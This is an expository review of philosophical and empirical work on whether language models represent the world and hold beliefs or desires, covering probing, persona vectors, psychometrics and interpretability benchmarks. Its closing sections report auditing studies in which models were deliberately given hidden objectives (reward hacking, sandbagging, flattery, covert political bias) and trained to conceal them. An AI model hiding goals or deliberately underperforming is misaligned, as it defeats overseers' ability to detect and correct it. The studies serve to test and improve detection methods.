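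So the network uses its record of the board. But the list of moves completely determines the board, so a critic can say that the network tracks only a complicated pattern in its input. The Eiffel Tower's location, by contrast, doesn't depend on what anyone has written. Millière and Buckner add that, according to later studies, Othello-GPT relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules instead of one consistent model of the board.

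### Maps inside the network

Other theories depend less on history. Structural-correspondence theories hold that a set of states represents something partly because the relations among the states match the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. The locations that Gurnee and Tegmark found form a rough map. Earlier, Abdou and colleagues compared models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional chart of colours. They found a modest but statistically significant match. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations.

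Williams warns that we can't conclude from such a match that a model represents places or colours. Matches are easy to find, because there is usually some way to map one structure onto another. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 study in which Gröger and colleagues found that much of the apparent similarity between different models' activations disappeared once they allowed for the greater chance of accidental matches in larger networks. A network may also match the world only because it matches the writing it was trained on. If people tend to mention neighbouring cities together, for example, their writing will have a structure a little like a map.

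Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the match, so that its success at a task depends on how good the match is. Rats have brain cells that each respond to a particular place. According to several theories of route planning, a rat searches the connections between these cells for the shortest way to a goal, so errors in this map should lead it astray. A text-only model doesn't travel. If its only task is to produce text, matching the structure of text might fully explain its success, and the real layout of Paris would add nothing to the explanation. Williams considers this a serious challenge but thinks such models may still represent the real world.

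To meet it, researchers would have to find a task on which the two explanations differ. They might distort the model's map of Paris and check whether its directions between landmarks go wrong as they would expect from the distortion, including for pairs of landmarks that its training text never mentions together. They would still need a standard for getting the task right, and some structural theories, including Shea's, use selection or learning to set that standard, so the account can still depend on the system's history.

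Some theories of meaning don't depend on a system's history. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers informational theories, which require a state to carry information about the world, and argues that probing provides strong evidence that models' states do. According to conceptual role theories, a concept's meaning comes from its connections to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill defend this approach for language models by pointing out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. Text contains a lot of evidence about these connections, so a model could learn them without dealing with the world directly. Critics reply that any change to one concept would then threaten to change all the others, and that connections among words don't explain what makes a sentence true. Swampman isn't a problem for either kind of theory, but each has to explain error without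 appealing to history.

### Testing for a misrepresentation

Millière and Buckner propose a test that researchers can run once they have adopted a theory of what a state is supposed to represent. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and one of its states has the function of representing the subject's number. That state may wrongly represent the subject as plural, or it may correctly represent it as singular while another part of the network responds to "cabinets" and pushes the verb towards the plural.

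Researchers can use a probe to check whether the state was set to singular or plural. If the probe indicates plural, they change the state to singular, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. If the model now produces "is", the original error probably came from a false representation. If it still produces "are", or if the probe indicated singular to begin with, they should look for the cause elsewhere.

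The test is informative because it can give a negative result, but it can't establish the function it assumes. Suppose instead the state's function was to record whether the nearest noun was singular or plural. It would still be set to plural after "cabinets", and shifting it would still correct the verb, but the state would have been accurate. Researchers could test many other sentences and show that the state nearly always matches the subject and occasionally matches the nearest noun instead. They would still need a theory of function to call the exceptions errors, as we did with the frog and the bee.

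### What experiments could settle

Controlled training could settle much of the dispute about behaviour. Researchers could train two small models on texts that differ only in which cipher is common, and see whether each does better on the cipher common in its own text. They could also test a model before and after post-training. If the accuracy gap between probable and improbable answers hardly changed, that would support McCoy and colleagues' guess that pretraining does most to shape a model. If the gap disappeared once developers rewarded correct answers, their analysis would apply to base models and much less to the assistants people use.

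Experiments could also clarify what training selects for, because word frequency, popular belief and truth don't always agree. For the question about deserts, researchers could train one copy of a model with judges who believe the answer is the Sahara and another with judges who look the answer up, then compare the states that produce each answer. If the first copy's states simply came to favour the Sahara, this would fit the description in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* But the copy might keep a state that favours Antarctica, while another part of the network learns to produce the answer its judges want. This would be some evidence that the network tracks facts separately from opinions, although patterns in the pretraining text might still explain that state.

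These experiments wouldn't show whether meaning depends on history. People who think it depends on present structure or use can study the finished network alone, while those who accept teleosemantics also need its training history. How much the question matters is also disputed, because *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can understand things without having states that are about the world.

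Even with the full history, we might not be able to put a state's meaning into words. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models' states may have partly or wholly alien contents, because their training was so unlike anything in our own past. A state might track a feature that helps with prediction or reward but has no word in any human language. Researchers who tested such a state only for "singular", "Paris" or "fly" would find a rough match and some apparent errors, some of which might not be errors.

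## Whether human psychological terms apply, and to what entity

If researchers found the state in a network that tracks what the woman thinks is in the popcorn bag, and showed that the network uses it, they would still have to decide whether to call it a belief and whether it belonged to the network or to the assistant character the network produces. Millière and Buckner report that philosophers disagree widely on the first question. Some consider it a category error to attribute beliefs to language models, some think it a useful fiction, and others think that models literally have beliefs.

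### The case from ancestry

People developed words such as "believes", "wants" and "reasons" to explain and predict one another. If we hear that a friend wants water, we can infer that she will feel relief when she drinks, look elsewhere if the tap is dry, and suffer if she finds none. These responses occur together because thirst evolved to keep animals alive, so we can expect most of them to occur together in our relatives the chimpanzees too.

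When a person wants to help, success usually pleases them and failure hurts. A sceptic can say that nothing similar ties these together in a language model, so if it writes that it wants to help, we can't infer that success would please it or failure would hurt. The sceptic can accept every experiment on the model's behaviour and still object to the word "want", because behaviour is only part of what the word implies.

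Millière and Buckner report a similar argument from some philosophers, who think evolution has tied consciousness too closely to metabolism and self-maintenance for a silicon chip to reproduce it. The argument is more convincing for desire than for belief, because belief has a less obvious connection with a body. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's list of eight typical features of desire, which include taking pleasure in seeming to get what one wants and wanting what one needs to survive and reproduce.

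The sceptic can also explain why we apply psychological terms so readily. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched triangles and circles move around a screen described pursuit, fear and escape. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review the theory that evolution favoured this habit because mistaking a bush for a predator is much less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush. They suggest the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, as people see faces in clouds. They add that this tendency doesn't make every such attribution wrong.

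We can have good reason to extend a word to new cases even without common ancestry. We say that birds, bats and aeroplanes fly because they all stay up in the air, although their wings have separate origins. It would be harder to say that a machine "digests". The sceptic's argument shows that we can't assume the features we associate with belief occur together in a model, but researchers can still test for each feature separately.

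### A technology for passing on culture

Other sceptics think language models should be compared with social technologies rather than with minds. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product, but has no knowledge of its own. A language model similarly summarises a vast amount of writing and lets people rework it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's replies. Shalizi (2025), one of the paper's four authors, says language models are more a new form of information retrieval than minds.

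Farrell and colleagues think people mistake models for agents because stories have always passed on information through invented characters. They call chatbots the successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi add that people have long talked about markets and nations as if they had intentions.

The view of language models as channels for culture explains well where they get their abilities, and it suits its proponents' main interest in how models will change society. It is less helpful about what happens inside a model. A library contains many stories about mistaken beliefs, but unlike a model, it can't answer a question about a new one. Being a channel for culture also doesn't rule out having a mind, since a human interpreter passes on other people's thoughts and has to understand them too.

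Farrell and colleagues say that models have no conception of truth and falsity, an empirical claim that other researchers have tested by examining models' activations. They also say that intelligent agents act on a changing world, revise their ideas about it and invent new goals, and that AI systems in 2025 were very far from doing so. Friedman and Duede describe models that search the web, write code, and draft and send emails. Such systems act on the world, though this doesn't show that they invent their own goals.

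### Habits of speech and habits of research

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, have a more practical complaint, which is that human comparisons limit what researchers think of trying. To measure how common the comparisons are, they took sentences that mention a system, network or model and had a small language model estimate which pronoun could replace it:

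A = log [P(he or she) / P(it)]

An abstract counts as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scores above 0, which means that a human pronoun fits better than a non-human one. Among 158,847 computer science papers, the share with anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. Among papers on language models, it rose from just over 40 per cent to 48 per cent.

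The measure is crude. One sentence is enough to count, and a harmless phrase such as "the model answers" could score highly because people usually do the answering. The figures therefore show how researchers write, not what they believe. Ibrahim and Cheng care more about five assumptions behind the wording:

- Humanlike methods are the best way to train models.
- Models must reason about human values to be safe.
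- Tests designed for people are suitable for models.
- Humanlike behaviour should be explained by humanlike intentions.
- Talking to a model is like talking to a person.

Their example of sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them, shows how the description of a behavior can affect the choice of remedy. Someone who thinks of sycophancy as a character flaw may try to fix it with a prompt about being independent, while someone who thinks of it as text that follows the user's wording too closely might look at the training data instead. In another example, Hao and colleagues questioned whether models have to reason in words. They fed a model's last internal state back into it as the next input, without turning it into a word first.

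Ibrahim and Cheng accept that human comparisons have been productive, and credit them with helping to inspire step-by-step reasoning. They want researchers to use other approaches as well. Their argument is a good one against relying on human terms by default, but it doesn't show that the terms don't apply to language models.

### The opposite mistake

The primatologist Frans de Waal called the opposite of anthropomorphism "anthropodenial". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to people who dismiss a model's ability because the model doesn't exercise it in a recognisably human way. Buckner's related term, "anthropofabulation", means comparing other creatures with an inflated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting a network's grammar to be almost perfect while excusing people's slips.

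Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, respond to the claim that a model is "just" a next-token predictor. By that reasoning, they reply, humans are just "next-child producers". The claim is another example of the redescription fallacy, but they also add an argument from neuroscience. Several leading theories hold that the brain, too, works largely by predicting its input, so anyone who thinks that prediction rules out cognition has to explain why it doesn't in people.

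Other critics say that a model is just a machine. Hussain and colleagues grant that a machine can't have cognition if cognition is human by definition, but they consider that definition too restrictive. Biologists learned a great deal by applying words such as "emotion" and "self-awareness" to animals. This precedent gives weaker support for applying them to models, because common ancestry was part of the reason for applying them to animals. Hussain and colleagues also answer only critics who don't say what a model lacks, and they don't argue that models think. They therefore don't answer the argument from ancestry, because critics who make it do say what is missing.

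In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two ways of being unfair to models. One is to assume that every failure shows a lack of ability. For example, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

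Webb and colleagues made a similar objection to the letter puzzles with reordered alphabets, arguing that they require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code. People also have to keep track of positions, but this may be easier for them because they can look back at the alphabet.

A model can also fail because it hasn't had enough computation. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can refine its internal state many times before answering. One test sentence was about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". Its weights and the question stayed the same, so the early mistake was poor evidence of what the model could do.

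The other kind of unfairness, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's success because it used an unfamiliar method. A chauvinist would say that Claude 3.5 Haiku wasn't really adding 36 and 59, because it didn't use the method children learn. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether Claude's method, however strange, works for sums in general. A lookup table of memorised sums would fail this test.

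Human thought is the only undisputed example we have, so one proposal is to start by looking for human abilities in language models, without insisting that they take the same form. This works well for addition, because everyone agrees on what counts as a right answer. It helps less with deciding whether a model "wants" something, because people disagree about what a system would have to do to qualify.

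### Giving models personality tests

Psychological questionnaires offer one way to test whether a human term applies to language models. People's answers to different questions about anxiety tend to rise and fall together, and separately from their answers about other traits, such as honesty. If models' answers showed the same pattern, that would be some reason to use the same terms for them.

Psychologists often measure how well the questions in a test go together with Cronbach's alpha. When every question has equal weight on a common scale, it is

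α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them. Ten questions with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81, which most psychologists would accept.

The results for models are mixed. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises several earlier studies. One found that an anxiety test was acceptably reliable for 6 of 12 models, and another found that a personality test was both reliable and valid for 8 of 18. Two studies applied factor analysis, which identifies groups of questions whose answers vary together, to models' answers to personality tests. The groups were arbitrary and didn't match those found in people's answers.

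*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. A single dimension accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variation between the models' scores. Because the questionnaires were meant to measure many different traits, this suggests that much of the difference between models has little to do with any particular trait. This may be because developers differ in how strongly they train their models to make a good impression.

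Two other studies are more favourable. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) tested two GPT and two LLaMA models against four standard kinds of validity. Three models passed all four tests, and LLaMA-2 failed only on whether its answers to questions about the same trait were consistent. The newer model in each family did better than the older one.

*MindShift* (2025) used the MMPI, a long questionnaire that clinicians use to assess personality and mental disorders. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was around 0.8 for most models, similar to its value for people. When prompts gave large Qwen-2 and LLaMA-3 models a strong tendency towards or away from a trait, the models' scores moved in the expected direction 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The study concludes that the MMPI is a valid test of personality in language models.

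Consistent answers to a personality questionnaire don't show that a language model has the trait being measured. A good novelist could fill in the MMPI consistently as a depressed character without being depressed. Alpha, a measure of how consistent the answers are, would be high because the novelist understood what the questions had in common, and the scores would change whenever the novelist chose a different character. A model trained on text about depression could do the same. To show that a score measures a trait of the model, researchers would need to show that it predicts the model's behavior in other situations, without a prompt that assigns it a personality.

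### Looking for beliefs and desires in the activations

Questionnaires depend on what a model writes. Other researchers look instead for internal states that do what beliefs do. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for such a state. It should usually be accurate, be consistent with the model's other beliefs, and work the same way across topics, and the model should use it.

The usual method is to train a probe on true and false sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" (true) and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" (false). Some early probes did well on sentences like these but worse than chance when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated sentences. A probe that had learned to recognise truth should have reversed its output when "not" was added. These probes had probably learned something more superficial, such as whether a sentence resembled a simple statement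 on Wikipedia.

Marks and Tegmark later found a direction in the activations of sufficiently large models that separates true statements from false ones across several sets of sentences. Changing the activations along this direction altered whether the model treated a statement as true. Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and another whose meaning flips when a sentence is negated. This may explain why the early probes failed, and it counts against the claim that models have no conception of truth at all. But Goldstein and Levinstein consider it unclear whether models use these states in a way that meets the fourth requirement.

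Friedman and Duede object that a state could meet all four requirements without being a belief. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides what she says and has to be fairly consistent. But acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief should change only with the evidence. A probe trained on true and false sentences can't distinguish acceptance from belief.

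Researchers could test whether a model's state is more like belief or acceptance by varying the stakes. They could tell the model that a bag holds popcorn, in some stories where a mistake about the contents would be trivial and in others where it would be dangerous. They could then check whether the state that marks the statement as true changes with the stakes. If it changed, it would be more like acceptance. If it stayed the same while the model's advice became more cautious, it would be more like belief.

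The same problem affects desires and intentions. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, features for the planned last word can affect the line before the model writes it, but features for a different rhyme may affect the line too. This could mean the model isn't committed to its plan. Friedman and Duede point out that people also keep a fallback in mind, which influences how they carry out their first plan. To tell whether the model is uncommitted or has a fallback, we would need to know what it does when its first plan becomes impossible.

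Goldstein and Levinstein think that complete access to a model's internals helps make up for how little we know about its behaviour. Friedman and Duede reply with an example from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields, and adjust their signals to avoid jamming each other's. Biologists mapped this response by applying signals to the fish's whole body. They realised that prey produces much more localised signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they then applied localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

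The example supports their claim that researchers need to study behaviour to know what to look for. But the biologists still had to find the mechanism, so it doesn't show that studying behaviour is enough. Friedman and Duede likewise want to combine broad behavioural testing with tools for studying a network's internals.

### The network, the conversation or the character

If a prompt makes a model score as depressed on the MMPI, it is unclear what the word "depressed" would apply to. It could be the network's weights, one conversation with its own text and activations, or the character the network produces in that conversation.

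Murray Shanahan and colleagues made this question prominent in 2023 by describing chatbots as playing roles. A network learns to continue text, and the start of a conversation resembles a script in which a helpful assistant talks to a user. The network continues the script with what such an assistant would say. We can say that the assistant wants to help, as we say that Hamlet wants revenge, without claiming that the network wants anything.

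"Role play with large language models" illustrates the difference between a chatbot's character and the underlying network with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot may say that it has picked one, but if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. The network may therefore never have settled on an object, even though the character it was playing had one in mind.

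Ibrahim and Cheng recommend this way of thinking for research on deception. They criticize researchers for treating a deceptive reply to a particular prompt as evidence that the model intended to deceive or tends to deceive in general. The network may instead have been playing a deceptive character that the prompt suggested. The behaviour can still cause harm, for example if the character sends someone a false email.

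The comparison with acting has a weakness. An actor has beliefs and feelings of his own, which is why we can say he is only playing a jealous husband. It isn't clear that a network has anything comparable apart from the roles it plays. If post-training makes it play the same character almost all the time, and stable internal states produce that character's behaviour, there may be little difference between playing the character and having its traits.

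Recent experiments have begun to show how networks represent characters. In 2025, Chen and colleagues made vectors for traits such as malice and sycophancy by comparing replies that showed the trait with replies that didn't, much as Lindsey made a vector for bread. Adding a trait's vector to the model's activations made the model show the trait. Training a model on flawed data could also shift its activations along the vector, and models with larger shifts tended to show the trait more strongly.

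In January 2026, Lu and colleagues reported a similar study of whole characters. They had three open models play 275 roles and compared the activations, which differed mainly in how much the role resembled the usual assistant. Pushing the activations away from those typical of the assistant made the models more willing to claim other identities. In ordinary conversation, discussing a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature also tended to move the activations away from the assistant's, while coding tasks kept them close.

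So a character depends partly on states that researchers can measure and change, and isn't only a reader's impression of the text. But both studies found these states by asking models to behave in a certain way, so they may have found how a network portrays malice rather than malice itself. The studies also show that one set of weights can produce many characters, and that the model can drift between them within a conversation.

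The meaning of a finding therefore depends on what we are studying. This would apply, for example, if a prompt describing an unhappy person raised a model's score for depression.

| What we are studying | What the higher score means | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The network can produce depressed answers as well as cheerful ones, so no single score describes it | How scores vary over many prompts, and what they are with no description |
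| The conversation | The description has put the network into a state that affects its answers for now | Whether that state also affects unrelated tasks in the same conversation |
| The character | The network is portraying someone who is depressed | Whether the portrayal stays consistent, and which internal states sustain it |

Friedman and Duede study conversations. They suggest varying the prompt, the tools available to the model and how much earlier text it is given, as well as the weights. This suits their interest in how models behave in use, but a result from one conversation may not hold in another.

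Different psychological words can apply to different entities. A model can name the capital of France in any conversation, so it makes sense to say this knowledge is in the weights. Whatever it registers about the woman with the popcorn exists only while it processes her story, so a belief about her would belong to the conversation. Words such as "honest" and "kind" fit the character best, since the same network can also play a liar.

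### Which words to use

One approach is to keep human psychological terms and define them by what researchers can measure. Millière and Rathkopf, for example, define "competence" as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. Definitions like this let researchers compare models with people and animals without first agreeing on whether models have minds.

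Psychological terms are hard to apply to language models because one term can have several definitions. According to Millière and Buckner, Keeling and Street examined three ways of measuring a model's confidence and consider all of them unreliable: asking the model, checking how often it repeats an answer, and using the probabilities it assigns to tokens. How often it repeats an answer, for example, depends on the temperature setting, which a user can change without changing anything the model has learned. Definitions of reasoning differ even more. Some philosophers require a thinker to take her premises as supporting her conclusion, while others count an animal's flexible use of similarities as reasoning. Two researchers could therefore agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it reasons.

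Researchers can also revise the terms. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", which resemble beliefs and desires but leave out features that may be peculiar to people. Freire and colleagues use "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but without humanlike motives or responsibility. With such terms, researchers can warn readers not to assume too much. But they have to decide which features to leave out, and people who think pleasure is essential to desire won't accept a version without it.

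Researchers could also coin new words for what they find inside networks, as they did with "function vector". They calculate a function vector from the outputs of certain attention heads while a model works through examples of a task. Adding it to the activations in a new context can make the model perform the task. Nothing in ordinary psychology quite corresponds to this. Farrell and Shalizi think some of a network's internal abstractions may not match any human concept, in which case an invented name would be less misleading than a borrowed one.

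New terms can also mislead, because they depend on researchers' tools. Sparse autoencoders produced readable features even from random networks, so a word coined for one of those features would not describe anything the network had learned. A purely technical vocabulary would also make it hard to ask whether a model solves the popcorn story the way a child does.

Human words seem best for abilities with a clear standard of success, such as adding numbers or answering questions about false-belief stories, provided that researchers define the words and say whether they describe the weights, the conversation or the character. "Desire" is riskier because readers will assume that getting what one wants feels good, so a revised term is safer. New words are most useful when researchers have measured a mechanism and shown what it does, but no existing word describes it well.

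## Which methods find an answer that is already known

Without an evolutionary, developmental or introspective record, researchers have little outside evidence to check a theory of how a language model works. They can still test a method on a system whose workings they already know, usually because they built it, and see whether the method gives the right answer. Concept injection tests self-reports this way, since the experimenter knows which concept the model should name. Researchers have tested other methods on a computer chip, on networks that carry out a known program, and on language models with a secret.

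### A microprocessor treated as a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its transistors and connections accurately enough for a simulation of it to run classic video games. In the simulation, Jonas and Kording could record all 3,510 transistors at once and damage any of them. They treated starting up each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a separate behaviour.

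Jonas and Kording first damaged the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still draw the opening frame of each of three games. All three games needed 1,560 of the transistors, and another 186 each mattered to only one game. Someone who knew nothing about chips might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading". A transistor does something very simple, such as helping to add two digits, and one game may happen to need it during start-up when the others don't.

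Other analyses gave equally plausible results. A few transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as some neurons in the visual system respond to brightness, but none of those that Jonas and Kording examined had a direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, but these were only by-products of its calculations. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, where the chip holds numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. During Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

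Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording recognised the patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. A researcher who did not know about clock signals would have found a regular pulse and had to guess what it was for.

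An engineering student can explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes a register or sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic. The student can also explain how the arithmetic unit uses adders, how adders use logic gates, and how gates use transistors. None of the analyses produced anything like this. Jonas and Kording had complete data with no noise, so more data wouldn't have helped.

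### Replies to the microprocessor study

One reply is that engineers designed the chip, whereas brains evolved and networks learn. Jonas and Kording agree that this calls for caution, but see little reason to expect the methods they tested to work better on a brain. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) recommends trained networks as a better test. Researchers have the same complete access to them as to the chip, and their units, like neurons, add up weighted inputs.

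Another reply is that the experiments were too crude. Starting a game involves a great many operations, and Jonas and Kording say that damaging transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single calculation. People who study language models can come much closer to isolating one operation. When Yao and colleagues compared "The key to the cabinet" with "The keys to the cabinet", the model had to do almost the same things for both, except for handling grammatical number. So the chip study gives more reason to doubt experiments on whole conversations than experiments on carefully matched sentences.

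In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) tried a better intervention, damaging several parts at once. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a 19-neuron network that plays Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people. Removing neuron 0 barely affected the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more harm than any other single cut.

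Neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. Another neuron excites it, and its connection back to itself keeps it quiet. If only that loop is cut, neuron 0 becomes active and the player freezes. If the exciting input is cut too, as happens when the whole neuron is removed, there is no activity to suppress and the network plays normally.

To find such interactions, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, which comes from the mathematics of dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members:

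φᵢ = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the score when only the parts in S are working, and the average is over the possible orders of switching the parts on. As a simplified example, suppose the only parts are the loop and the exciting input, and the network scores 1 if it plays and 0 if it freezes. It freezes when only the input is working and plays in the other three cases. Switching on the loop adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after the input, so its value is 1/2. Switching on the input adds −1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after the loop, so its value is −1/2. Cutting the input alone would have changed nothing, so a researcher who made one cut at a time would have ignored it.

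The method takes a lot of computation. Nineteen neurons allow over 500,000 combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orderings of the neurons. A Shapley value measures how much a part contributes but not what it does. To work out the role of neuron 0, Fakhar and Hilgetag looked at the activity of the few parts they had picked out using the values.

Better interventions have had some success in biology too. *Connectomes*, an article on maps of the brain's wiring, describes a simulation of a whole fly brain in which researchers silenced or activated neurons. Experiments on living flies confirmed predictions from the simulation. This is a better result than Jonas and Kording's analyses produced, but one can predict the effect of silencing a neuron without knowing what the neuron computes.

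### Transformers that follow a known program

For language models, a more relevant test would use transformers that carry out a known procedure. A tool called Tracr can make them by converting a short program written by a researcher into a transformer's weights, without any training. But these transformers are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no part of them represents several things at once. A method could therefore do well on them and fail on an ordinary network.

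Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to follow the same programs. They assigned each step of a program to particular parts of the network, then used patching during training. The network receives one input, b, but some of its activations come from a run on another input, s. Training reduces two quantities, along with the ordinary error in the network's answers:

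matching loss = Σ difference between (program on b, with one step taken from s) and (network on b, with that step's parts taken from s)

strictness loss = Σ difference between (right answer for b) and (network on b, with some other part taken from s)

One of their networks does a version of the John and Mary task. When b is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary". Suppose Mary gives the drink in s, and we copy only the activations of the part that detects the repeated name from s into the run on b. The program would now exclude "Mary" and answer "John", so the matching loss trains the network to do the same. The strictness loss trains it to keep the same answer when the copied activations come from a part with no assigned step.

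InterpBench's new idea is the second loss. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without it, some parts outside the intended circuit strongly affected the output, so the circuit treated as the known answer would have been wrong. Those parts had very little effect when the loss was included. The networks' weights also looked much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's did.

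A researcher can then run an automatic method for finding circuits and compare its result with the real circuit. Suppose that 10 of a network's 50 connections belong to the circuit, and a method picks out 12, of which 8 are right. It has found 80 per cent of the circuit and wrongly included 10 per cent of the connections outside it. Without a known circuit, researchers could check only whether the network still does its task using the 12 connections.

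Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them and discards those that make little difference, clearly beat a method that searches for a set of parts to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on circuits that people had worked out by hand gave a much less clear result. A fast method that estimates each connection's effect instead of measuring it did poorly, but a refined version that combines several estimates was competitive with ACDC. The fast method's poor results support Yao and colleagues' decision to check the results of a similar estimation method with real interventions.

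InterpBench has grown to 86 networks, but each does only one small task and has too few features to test sparse autoencoders. The benchmark also mostly tests whether a method can pick out the relevant parts of a network, which is only a start. Sharkey and colleagues divide the study of a network into splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Jonas and Kording had a perfect map of a microprocessor's parts and connections and still couldn't describe what most of the parts did.

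### Models with something to hide

Researchers can also plant a secret in a full-sized language model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high marks in training without doing what the developers wanted, and then trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it.

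Investigators did worse in a second exercise of this kind, in which some models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports that investigators who could only give the models inputs and read their outputs couldn't identify which ones were sandbagging.

Such exercises are realistic but poor at comparing methods. There were only four teams, and a team may succeed because its members are skilled or lucky rather than because of its tools. The same people also can't repeat the exercise, since they now know the answer. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the human teams with AI investigators, which start afresh every time, though they still had only the one model with the planted objective.

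*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 56 models, each made by planting one of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours include always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The team planted each behaviour in two ways. It trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. Both kinds of model often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. It trained half the models on answers that another model had rewritten to remove the disclosure. It did the same with the other half but also trained them to avoid the original answers, and these models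 hid the behaviour better.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could question the target in every investigation and use one additional tool in most. It then gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if another model judged any of them right. It made 16 attempts with each of 13 set-ups on every target, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

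Some of the tools only change how the investigator feeds text to the target. The investigator can write the first words of the target's reply, have the target write the user's next message, or give it plain text to continue instead of a conversation. The table shows how often the investigator succeeded across all 56 models.

| Tool, in addition to conversation | Access needed | Extra work | Success (%) |
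|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | None | 35.5 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic tester | Ordinary chat | Running Petri on 106 scenarios for each target | 30.9 |
| Any of the three changes to the text, used directly | Control over the raw text | The investigator writes each prompt | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Starting the target's reply, with a helper | Control over the raw text | Another model writes many varied prompts | 51.6 |
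| Writing the user's message, with a helper | Control over the raw text | The same | 53.2 |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | Control over the raw text | The same | 58.0 |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | Activations | Making a vector from honest and dishonest replies | 22.3 |

The best tools worked without access to the target model's internals, but they required more control over the text than a chat window gives. Many commercial services don't allow that control.

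Besides honesty steering, the investigator tried four tools that use activations. The first was a sparse autoencoder. The second was the logit lens, which turns activations from a middle layer into the words they would produce if the network stopped there. The third was activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in ordinary language. The fourth pushed the target's activations in a direction associated with confessing.

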